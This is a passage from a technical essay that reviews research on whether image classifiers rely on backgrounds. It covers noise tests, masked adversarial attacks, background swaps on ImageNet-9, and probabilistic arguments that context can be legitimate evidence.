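| Swin-S | transformer | 93.6% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 0.22 |
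| ViT-T | transformer | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | transformer, zero-shot | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

Singla and colleagues highlight the first two rows, where EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by only 0.37 points in clean accuracy but by 9.23 points in core accuracy. Clean accuracy alone would give little reason to prefer either model.

EfficientNet-B4 is an odd example, however, because background noise raised its accuracy by 4 points. Three other networks also improved, two of them by less than half a point. The background may have been misleading B4, so that adding noise there helped, which would fit the view. Or B4's reported accuracy on clean images may be too low for some technical reason. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network from the same family, scored 89.5% on clean images, more than B4. If B4's clean score is too low, the two networks in the comparison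 weren't equal to begin with.

A bigger problem with the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks is that RCS and the premise can lead to opposite conclusions. According to the premise, a drop in accuracy under background noise shows that a network uses the background. ViT-T, a very small transformer, had the largest such drop of all 42 networks, at 24 points. Yet its RCS of 0.52 is the fourth highest, because noise on the object reduced its accuracy even more. DeiT-B has a low RCS but lost only 1.1 points to background noise, while ResNet-50 lost 7.8. The low scores of transformers therefore show that noise on the object harms them little more than noise on the background does, not that background noise harms them more than it harms convolutional networks.

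Even that overstates the difference, because when both accuracies are high, RCS depends on the ratio of the two error rates, which include mistakes the network makes without any noise. DeiT-B mislabelled 4.2% of the clean images, 5.4% with noise outside the core and 8.4% with noise inside it, so noise did not cause most of the 5.4%. Counting only the accuracy lost to noise, noise on the object did 3.7 times as much damage as noise on the background for DeiT-B, and 4.5 times as much for ResNet-50. The two models differ much less on this measure than in their RCS scores of 0.22 and 0.46. For Swin-S the ratio is above 9, but it is not very reliable because background noise lowered accuracy by only half a point.

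The finding about CLIP is better supported. For CLIP ViT-B/16, noise on the object did only 2.4 times as much damage as noise on the background, one of the lowest ratios among the 42 networks. But the comparison put zero-shot CLIP at a disadvantage, because most of the other networks had been trained on the labels of the test images. The test and training images of Salient ImageNet-1M add up to 1,281,167, which is the whole ImageNet training set.

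Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that transformers may lack a useful built-in assumption that convolutional networks have, or that CLIP's use of text may give it another way to learn spurious cues. They also wonder whether the heavy data augmentation used to train many transformers, such as random cropping and recolouring, damages the object and makes the network rely more on the background. None of these explanations fits every result. Training without labels, for example, lowered RCS by 0.15 in ResNets but raised it by 0.10 in transformers.

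A separate analysis in the same work used no noise, so it helps answer the objection that the grain itself causes the failures. For each class, Singla and colleagues compared the images that the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose neurons the workers had judged, wrongly assigned to it with those that it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more strongly and the core neurons less strongly than the correct ones did. For example, the network labelled a fireboat an "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, with the spurious neurons more active on the correctly assigned images. In the remaining 223 of the 324 classes analysed, the activations of the two kinds of neuron didn't differ in opposite directions. This is only a correlation, but it comes from unaltered photographs, and it suggests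 that background cues cause real mistakes in at least some classes.

### Ten classes with human outlines

Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar noise study on RIVAL10, their dataset of photographs with human-drawn outlines. Each of its ten classes combines two ImageNet classes. "Ship", for instance, covers ocean liners and container ships. The researchers trained only a new final layer for each pretrained network. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 91.8% to 99.7%, so every network could do the task. They tested each network in about 350,000 trials on roughly 5,000 test images.

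On average, noise on the object hurt the networks' performance more than noise on the background. This counts against the strong version of the view, that classifiers mostly ignore the object. But Moayeri and colleagues found many images where background noise hurt performance more. These images were especially common in some classes, and were frequent for ships and birds across models of similar size. Inspecting images where the networks seemed to attend to the background suggested that they relied on water and coasts for ships, and on twigs and branches for birds.

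They also greyed out single parts of objects, such as a beak or the wheels of a car. For most combinations of part and network, accuracy fell by less than one point, and the largest average drop was about 3.5 points, for CLIP ResNets. So the networks hardly needed the features that people would point to. But the networks weren't necessarily using the background, since a bird without a beak still has wings and feathers.

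Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS, the same formula as RCS but with human outlines) of any network type. SimCLR, a ResNet trained without labels to match altered copies of the same image, had the second lowest. The low score of adversarially trained ResNets agrees with the 42-network comparison. This agreement is useful evidence because the two studies used masks from different sources, but it isn't fully independent because they share authors, a formula and many networks.

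The results for transformers agree less well. Their RFS rises with the noise level, and at low levels it was sometimes below that of ResNets. The 42-network comparison used only one level, $\sigma = 0.25$, which is close to the second-lowest of the seven levels in RIVAL10. Its finding that transformers depend more on the background therefore comes from the low end of the noise range, where transformers have their lowest RFS.

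When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out the whole background, transformers did well, while adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. They then retrained the final layer on images with grey backgrounds, and only the transformers got back to their usual performance. Transformers may use the background when it is there, but they evidently also keep enough information about the object to manage without it. (Grad-CAM maps wouldn't have shown these differences between networks, because their overlap with the object was similar for networks with very different RFS.)

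Distinguishing ten classes as different as frogs and trucks is easy, and Moayeri and colleagues admit that they can't predict what would happen on a harder task. Networks might have to rely more on the details of the object, or they might use every available cue, including the background.

### Newer networks

The networks in these noise studies date from 2021 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published core and spurious accuracies, or RFS scores, for image models released in 2025 or 2026. The figures above therefore describe only older networks, and transformers may not rank below convolutional networks among current models.

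In the closest recent work, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) used a different method and tested older networks. They examined three versions of ViT-B/16, a transformer design from 2020 that cuts each image into 196 patches. They removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell. Their main score divides the largest fall from removing a patch outside the object's box by the largest fall from removing one inside it, so a score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

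On images that all three versions labelled correctly, the mean score was 0.64 for the version trained with labels, compared with 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which learned their features without labels. The three share one architecture, so the difference must come from training. On images that at least one version got wrong, the scores rose to between 0.83 and 0.94, which fits the idea that background cues lead to mistakes.

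The method has limitations, though. The highest scores on correctly labelled images belonged to classes such as ping-pong ball, space bar and puck, where the object can occupy only one patch. Kang and colleagues note that a network may have to use context in such pictures. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that covers a large area, such as the sea behind the invented gull.

Researchers have tested newer models mainly by changing the background instead of adding noise. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that a new model trained on images and text scored 96.96% on original photographs, 91.01% with backgrounds from the same class and 79.75% with backgrounds from random classes. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested CLIP and the similar model SigLIP on bird images. Switching between land and water backgrounds moved the models' decision margins about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as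 switching to another background of the same type. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that the classes that depend heavily on the background tend to be the same across versions of CLIP, and attributes this mainly to the classes and the dataset rather than to any one model.

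## The view that these tests measure sensitivity, not reliance

The argument in the previous section depends on what "use" means. Singla and colleagues infer that a model uses a region if noise there lowers its accuracy. This follows if "use" means sensitivity, but not if it means reliance, which requires that the scenery in the original picture helped produce the label.

A kitchen scale shows the difference between sensitivity and reliance. If an apple sits on one side of the tray, pressing on the empty side changes the reading, even though that side contributed nothing to the original reading.

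### Attacking pixels that contributed nothing

Take an invented linear classifier that reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs. Each input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so mid-grey is zero. The classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$M = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The margin $M$ is the correct class's lead over its rival, and the label is correct as long as $M$ is above zero. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. The object covers a quarter of the image (37,632 inputs) and the background covers the rest (112,896 inputs). In the background, the signs of the weights alternate so finely that the contributions from ordinary scenery cancel out. The margin on this picture is 3, all of it from the object.

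An attacker now shifts every background input by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin falls by 112,896 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 3.54, and the label changes. The same attack on the object lowers the margin by only 1.18, so the label stays the same. A tester comparing the two results would conclude that the background matters three times as much as the object, even though the object supplied the whole margin.

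With a budget of $\epsilon$ per input, an attack on a region $R$ lowers the margin by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in R} |w_i|$$

The pixel values don't appear in this formula, so the attack would be exactly as effective if the background showed a car park instead of the sea. We therefore can't infer from its success whether the sea contributed to the classification.

The factor of three is just the ratio of the two areas. An area-matched control would remove it, but the result would still be misleading. Attacking a piece of background as large as the object would also lower the margin by 1.18, so the two regions would appear to matter equally.

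Random noise behaves very differently, because its changes mostly cancel. Noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ typically moves the margin by

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{i \in R} w_i^2}$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ on the background, this is 0.25 × 0.001 × 336, or about 0.08. The noise typically changes each pixel several times as much as the attack, but it changes the margin only about a fortieth as much. This is because an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows with its square root. An attack therefore measures the worst case for a region, and noise measures something closer to the average case.

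Noise on the object would move the margin by only about 0.05, so the noise test wouldn't show that this classifier relies on the object either. Grey fill gives the right answer. A grey background leaves the margin at 3, and a grey object brings it down to 0. (This works because a linear classifier can't find a grey region unfamiliar. A deep network can.)

### A cue that survives noise

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose another classifier uses only the average blue value of the background and outputs "waterbird" if that average is above zero. In a picture of a gull at sea, the average is 0.2.

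Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 makes the sea look very grainy, but it typically shifts the average blue value by only 0.0013 because the average is taken over 37,632 values. Clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range would lower the average to about 0.19. The masked attack, limited to 8/255, can lower it only to 0.17. The classifier still predicts "waterbird" in both cases. If the tester puts the gull in front of a forest with an average blue value of −0.1, the prediction changes to "landbird".

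| Change to the background | Linear classifier, which relies only on the object | Mean-colour classifier, which relies only on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Attack of 8/255 per input | label changes | label stays |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ | label stays | label stays |
| Grey fill | label stays | no evidence left |
| Swap from sea to forest | label stays | label changes |

A tester who ran only the masked attack would be wrong about both classifiers.

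Learning a shortcut can also make a real network harder to attack. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 photographs with one colour channel raised slightly across each image. Most images from five classes got a red tint, and most from the other five got a green one. When the tint was a better guide to the class, the networks were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest versions of the cue was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The tint covered the object as well as the background, so these networks aren't quite equivalent to the mean-colour classifier.

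### Patches, larger budgets and distant pixels

The linear example shows only what is possible. Experiments on deep networks suggest that something similar happens in practice, and that flips like those on the nine photographs in the previous section are weak evidence of reliance.

The attack in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) replaces a small square near a corner of the photograph with optimised noise. The square covers about 2% of the image and is placed to avoid the main object. It changed Inception v3's original label in 98% of trials. In at least three quarters of them, the network gave a label the attackers had chosen, with at least 90% confidence. These patches could take values that no real pixel can have, which Karmon and colleagues compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. They also made patches that stayed within the valid range and were meant to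 work on any image. Those changed the label in 79% of attempts on new photographs.

This result is unusually good evidence for the sensitivity view because the label changed due to the precise pattern of the noise, not because the corner's original content was lost. When Karmon and colleagues moved a patch made for a single image by one pixel, the network went back to its original label with high confidence, even though the patch still hid almost exactly the same part of the photograph.

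The patches that work on many images need a different explanation. Many of them contain fur, eyes or the overall shape of the target class, and some look like a miniature version of it. The network may be responding to the patch as if it were a second object. This response could be a weakness, but it isn't evidence that the network relied on the corner of the unaltered photograph.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, introduced "dual-perturbation" attacks, which make small changes to the foreground and larger ones to the background. They wanted attacks that people could see but wouldn't find suspicious, so in two of their three datasets they defined the foreground as the pixels where a model of human eye movements predicted people would look. The attack can also include a term that keeps the altered background from drawing attention.

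They tested a ResNet-34 that had learned to resist ordinary attacks with a total magnitude of 2.0. Its accuracy fell below 10% when the attack could make changes of size 2.0 in the foreground and 20.0 in the background. This doesn't show that the network relied on the background, because the attacker had ten times as large a budget there. With the same budgets, an attacker could move the margin of the invented linear classifier by 6.7 through the background and by 0.4 through the object. That classifier would fail too, and it relies entirely on the object. (The test set was also small, at 100 images.)

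An attack can work even when the altered pixels are far from the targeted ones. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They altered only static things such as roads and buildings, and tried to make the networks label cars and other vehicles as background. They then kept the altered pixels a minimum distance from any moving object. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that received the attackers' chosen label.

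| Network | No minimum distance | At least 50 pixels | At least 100 pixels | At least 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet are built on the same ResNet but differ in receptive field, the area of the scene that can affect a given pixel's label. FCN mostly uses nearby pixels, while PSANet connects every location to every other. The attack could change a pixel by up to half the brightness range, so not all the changes were faint, but FCN withstood the attack under the same limit.

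Nakka and Salzmann conclude that networks which use more context are more accurate on clean images but also easier to attack by perturbing distant regions. This partly supports the view that failure exposes reliance, since PSANet was designed to use context and evidently benefits from it. But the attack shows only that changing a distant wall can affect the label given to a car, not that the wall's ordinary appearance helped the network recognise the car. An image classifier normally pools its features over the whole picture before choosing a label, so almost every background pixel can affect that label.

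A perturbation can have a strong effect inside the network without much affecting its decision. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, changed one pixel at a time in CIFAR-10 images and tracked the effect through a ResNet. In some cases the effect had spread widely by the last layers, where it was about as strong as the original signal. One such change, to a picture of an aeroplane, lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%.

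### The reply that attacks exploit real features

Defenders of the first view can reply that the linear example assumes its conclusion by stipulating that the background pattern is meaningless. A trained network presumably has its weights for a reason. If a faint background pattern does predict the label, an attack that reverses the pattern alters evidence that the network uses.

The best support for this reply comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

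$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues claim that networks learn many such features because training rewards anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

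"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial changes contain information that helps classify ordinary images. The researchers picked a random class for each training photograph, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that class, and relabelled it to match. A slightly altered dog might now be labelled "cat", so the labels looked random to a person. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. The changes that made the ordinary network classify a dog as a cat must therefore have contained information about real cats.

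Some of that information may have been visible features that leaked into the changes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that relabelled images by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong class, so learning from them would have lowered the network's test accuracy. It still got 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who were initially sceptical of the finding later replicated and extended it.

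An attack doesn't necessarily exploit a real feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that reflect flaws in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and note that a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from Nakkiran's examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should help under several ways of training a network, and disputes that non-robust features do.

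A newer account explains the retraining result without treating the attacked pattern as a cue in its own right. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions that represent different features overlap slightly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that attackers exploit this overlap. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with a network's feature for a bird's bill. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the bill feature by 0.5, even though the bill in the image is unchanged. On this account, an attack on the water could flip the label by interfering with features of the bird. A new network could still learn something from the altered images because the interfering features are useful.

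The evidence for this comes mostly from toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units. In these models, more superposition made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis found only indirect signs that such training reduces superposition in a real ResNet-18. The two explanations may also be compatible. In the toy model from Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training against attacks discarded exactly the 70 features out of 100 that he had made faint, which left fewer features to superpose. That model reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them, so the result is only suggestive.

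Even if Ilyas and colleagues are right about most attacks, their result wouldn't show that the background decides the label. Suppose the background in the linear example contains a faint pattern that raises the margin from 3 to 3.3. This takes an average signal of only 0.7/255 per input, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. The 8/255 attack reverses the pattern and lowers the margin to −0.24, so the label changes. Erasing the pattern only lowers it to 3, so the label stays the same. The classifier relies on the background a little, but the attack makes it look as if the background decides the label.

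### Why resisting attacks can mean relying more on the background

In the 42-network comparison by Singla and colleagues, the average relative core sensitivity (RCS) was 0.44 for ordinary ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training alters each batch of training images to attack the current network and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. If the background mattered to networks mainly through faint, non-robust features, this training should make them rely more on the object, but the lower RCS suggests that they rely on it less.

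Moayeri and colleagues, in the paper with the tinted images, got a similar result with background swaps, which suggests that the effect isn't just a quirk of noise tests. They examined 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Ten had trained against attacks that limit the total size of the change ($\ell_2$ attacks), and ten against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value ($\ell_\infty$ attacks). Nine of the $\ell_2$ networks and five of the $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger BG-Gap than ordinary ResNets did. The BG-Gap is the accuracy lost when the new background comes from a random class instead of the right one. For a ResNet-50 trained against the largest $\ell_2$ attacks, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger gap between common and rare pairings than the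 ordinary network of the same design.

Their explanation is that a network can become more robust by spreading its weight across several cues. Suppose it puts a weight of 1 on a single cue from the bird. An $\ell_2$ attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can then lower the score by $\epsilon$. If the network instead puts a weight of 0.5 on the bird cue and 0.5 on an equally strong cue from the water, the attacker has to divide the budget and can lower the score by only $0.71\epsilon$. Using the water makes the network more robust to this attacker but causes more mistakes when the water is missing.

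An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both cues by the full $\epsilon$ at once, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. Using the water then helps only if it differs between classes by more than the bird does, so that the same change damages it less. This fits the weaker results for $\ell_\infty$ training. It also fits an exception, which is that RCS fell as the $\ell_2$ training attacks grew larger but didn't fall under $\ell_\infty$ training. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that background cues are fainter when there are 1,000 classes to tell apart, which would make them easier for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker to alter.

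The effect doesn't always go in the same direction, though. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed linear classifiers on simulated data and found that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious cue when the cue is moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation is very strong, the perturbations help only if the real feature is easy enough to learn.

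Adversarial training made the 20 ResNets harder to attack, but many of them became more dependent on the background. A tester who used resistance to attack to rank the models' reliance on the background would often get the order backwards.

The results also show that a robust cue need not be part of the object. In an image of a bird, a large expanse of blue water is a robust cue because no faint change can remove it, whereas an attacker can easily reverse a faint texture in the bird's feathers. Adversarial training discourages the use of the feather texture and may leave the water as one of the best cues.

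### Experiments that could separate the readings

Ilyas and colleagues altered whole images, so their experiment can't say whether background attacks exploit real background cues. A masked version could:

1. Assign every class a wrong target class by a fixed rule, so that, say, every gull becomes a truck.
2. Attack only the background of each training photograph until an ordinary network gives the target label.
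3. Relabel the photographs with their target classes and train a new network on them from scratch.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network would learn the wrong answer from both the visible gull and the visible sea. If it still did better than chance, the background changes must have contained features that predict the real classes. Otherwise, the attack would look more like a flaw in the first network.

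Even if this succeeded, the attack might have added faint object features to the background, much as some of the *LaVAN* patches contain fur and eyes. The tester could check by running the new network on scenes with their objects removed and on objects with their backgrounds removed. Good performance on the empty scenes would suggest that the attack had used real background cues.

An easier experiment would compare attacks and replacements on the same photographs. For each image, the tester would record the smallest background attack that changes the label and how often the label changes across many replacement backgrounds. If the labels of easily attacked images also tend to change when the background is replaced, the attack is at least a rough guide to reliance. If the two measurements are unrelated, the attack measures something other than reliance.

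The cleanest test would be to plant a cue in the backgrounds of the training pictures. Several networks of the same design would each be trained with backgrounds that predict the label to a different known degree, from not at all to almost perfectly, and then put through the masked attack. A measure of reliance should rise with the strength of the planted cue. The tinted CIFAR-10 images come close to this design, but the networks trained with the strongest cue were the hardest to attack.

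## The view that the background can be legitimate evidence

Planted cues might settle whether a classifier relies on the background, but not whether it is wrong to do so. Someone who sees a white speck over the open sea and says "gull" is also relying on the background, and is usually right.

People who hold the third view can accept that a good test measures what a classifier relies on. They object to concluding that a classifier relies on the wrong features because it relies on the background. Which features are right depends on the task, and a tester can't learn what the task is by changing pixels.

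### One mountain, six classes

The clearest example is the mountain neuron that Singla and colleagues found, which is spurious for marmot and two other classes but core for valley and two others. Suppose that the same noise over the mountain lowers a network's accuracy by 30 points for both marmots and valleys. The drop is a fault for marmots but what we should want for valleys. The only difference is whether a mountain is part of what the class name means, which Singla and colleagues had to learn from people.

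Wang and Lu avoid the question by counting a cue as evidence whenever the model uses it, whether or not it should. This definition is sensible for tracing what happens inside a network, but it can't show that the network has made a mistake.

Some classes hardly make sense without their surroundings. A space bar is a blank strip of plastic, and the keyboard around it makes it a space bar. The workers judged all five of the network's main features for that class spurious. This was correct under the definition they had, but a network that ignored the keyboard would be worse at the task.

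The lit match from the first section is a different sort of case, because a match is easy to recognise when no glare hides it. In the photograph that Singla and colleagues show, most of the match is also outside the frame. Their network's core features for "matchstick" responded weakly to this picture and its spurious features responded strongly, yet the network labelled it correctly. The same pattern led the network to call a fireboat an airship, so someone who looked only at the activations couldn't tell the correct decision from the wrong one. Singla and colleagues warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences.

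### When the best guess follows the background

People also use context, and as Xiao and colleagues note, they may need it when the object is blurry or distorted. Probability theory explains why this is sensible. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and that within each group the look of the bird and the choice of background are independent. Write $o$ for what the bird's pixels show and $b$ for the background. The odds that the bird is a waterbird are then

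$$\frac{P(\text{water}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{land}\mid o,b)} = \frac{P(o\mid \text{water})}{P(o\mid \text{land})} \times \frac{P(b\mid \text{water})}{P(b\mid \text{land})}$$

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, so a water background multiplies the odds that the bird is a waterbird by 19.

In a close-up of a landbird over water, the bird's pixels might favour "landbird" by 1,000 to 1. The water reduces the odds to about 53 to 1, so the label is still right. If the bird is distant and blurred, and its pixels favour "landbird" by only 3 to 1, the water shifts the odds to about 6 to 1 for "waterbird". That label is the best guess for photographs of this kind, even though it is wrong for this bird. A classifier that weighed its evidence perfectly would therefore fail some background swaps, and more of them when the object is small or unclear.

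### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues measured the BG-Gap using background swaps from ImageNet-9, the best-known test of background use. To build it, they grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. They kept only photographs with exactly one annotated box, cut out the objects with GrabCut, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They made seven altered versions of every set. The table shows how accurately a ResNet-50 classified each version after they had trained it on a larger collection of ordinary photographs from the same classes.

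| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | always from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
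| Only-BG-T | box filled with strips of background | unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged | 34.0% |

Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on backgrounds labelled 42% to 49% of ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would give 11%, so the backgrounds alone contain a good deal of information. Part of this comes from the size of the box removed to hide the object, since fish and insects tend to fill different amounts of the frame. A network trained only on objects against black still labelled about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

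The BG-Gap (Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand) was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference by ImageNet's finer classes and larger amount of data, but neither accounted for much of it.

The most quoted result is that 87.5% of objects have some background that makes the network output the background's class. The search used natural backgrounds with no optimised pixels, so the objection that any network has adversarial examples doesn't apply. The figure is still a worst case, because an object counts if any one of many backgrounds fools the network. If each of 200 backgrounds had an independent 1% chance of fooling the network on a given object, at least one would succeed for 87% of objects. Success rates vary much more between real backgrounds. The most effective insect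 background fooled the network on 52% of the objects that weren't insects, and all the insect backgrounds together fooled it on 67%. The 87.5% figure therefore shows that a bad background exists for most objects, but accuracy on Mixed-Rand is a better guide to how often an arbitrary background causes an error.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a network needs the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set of originals labelled about 35% of test images correctly as whole photographs but incorrectly with a random background. The original background misled it on only 3% of images, meaning that it gave the same wrong label to the whole photograph and to the background alone, but the right one after a swap. On ordinary photographs, the background therefore helped far more often than it hurt, as the third view would predict.

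The 35% is probably too high, though. A random background damages the cut-out and points to another class, so it isn't a fair test of the object alone. The same network scored 53.6% with random backgrounds and 63.2% with black ones.

Another comparison in their results suggests that context added little accuracy on these photographs. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background is uninformative, scored 73.2% on the original images, and one trained on Mixed-Same, where it is informative, scored 75.0%. The network trained on the originals scored 86.0%, so most of the Mixed-Rand network's shortfall seems to come from training on composites, and only about 2 points from not having learned how backgrounds relate to classes. ImageNet-9 has broad classes and mostly large, clear objects, and under the probability argument the background should matter least for such images.

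More accurate networks were slightly better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed. MobileNetV3, the least accurate of the ImageNet-trained networks, got 15.7% on Only-BG-T and had a BG-Gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate one got 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points. This pattern would be expected if a network relies on context mainly when the object is unclear.

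### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Swapping the background affects the odds above differently from removing it, although noise, grey fill and background swaps are often treated as interchangeable ways to remove it. An ideal removal replaces the factor of 19 with 1, while a swap from water to land replaces it with 1/19, which changes the log odds by twice as much.

A distant waterbird's own pixels might favour "waterbird" by 3 to 1, and the water around it might raise the combined odds to 57 to 1. If the tester removes the background, the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the label stays right. If the tester swaps in a forest, the odds become 19 to 3 for "landbird". Removing the background tests whether the classifier can manage with missing evidence, while swapping it tests which evidence prevails when the two conflict, so a classifier can pass the first test and fail the second without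 inconsistency.

On ImageNet-9, accuracy was 89.9% with a supporting background, 84.1% with none, and 71.2% when the background always came from a wrong class. These figures only roughly separate the benefit of a supporting background from the harm of a misleading one, because filling the background with black, like replacing it with noise, is an imperfect way to remove it.

In a much newer test, classifiers did better on flat grey than on nearly every real background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of animal and vehicle, pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and compared each combination with the same objects on grey. Average accuracy across the 20 classifiers used to rank the combinations was lower than on grey for 58 of the 64 combinations, and no more than 1.3 points higher for the other six. Aeroplanes lost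 51 points on buildings and 5.5 points even on sky, where one would expect the background to help. The backgrounds seem to have lowered accuracy by competing with the object, and there is little sign that they supported it. However, a comparison with grey can't rule out that a real background just makes an object harder to pick out.

Li then gave each kind of object its own kind of background and looked for the pairing on which the 20 classifiers did worst. On new photographs, 14 classifiers that hadn't been used to choose this pairing averaged 43.7% on it, against 50.3% on random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Different classifiers therefore have some of the same trouble with particular backgrounds. Most of the drop came from a few kinds of object, especially aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Rarity alone doesn't explain these two cases. In the photo collection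 Li used, 37% of the pictures with an aeroplane also show a building, while only 2% of those with a truck show the sea.

The size of a response can't show whether a background cue has vanished or reversed. *DECAF* (You, 2026) demonstrates this with models trained on simple 3D shapes. Changing the wall colour left the effect of the object's colour intact in some models, removed it in others and reversed it in the rest. The average size of the response had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often the labels swapped, while a score that counts only responses opposed to the original effect had a correlation of 0.96.

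The same work audited 72 models on ImageNet-9, including 24 off-the-shelf classifiers. It compared cases where changing the background produced responses of almost equal size but different behaviour. Splitting each response into parts correctly identified a behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% using size alone, which is about as good as guessing among three options. A tester can get some of the benefit with less work by recording which wrong label the classifier gives. If a dog on a reef is labelled a "fish", the new background has probably outweighed the dog, whereas a label of "musical instrument" is more likely to come from a damaged cut-out.

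### Small objects

If classifiers use evidence sensibly, the background should matter more as the object shrinks. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, built a benchmark that can check this. They cropped objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes by inpainting, and pasted each object at one of three sizes, in the centre or in a corner, onto its own inpainted background or a random one. The table shows the results for centred objects with ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network that is 85.9% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

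| Share of the image that the object covers | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 points |
| 14% | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 points |
| 25% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 points |

The difference tripled as the object shrank, and the other four networks also lost much more accuracy with the smallest objects than with the largest. Moving the object to a corner usually lowered accuracy further, but less than shrinking it did. Fatima and colleagues found that classes with small or off-centre objects tend to be easier to recognise from the background alone, although the correlation is weak. Networks may have learned to use context where the object provides the least information.

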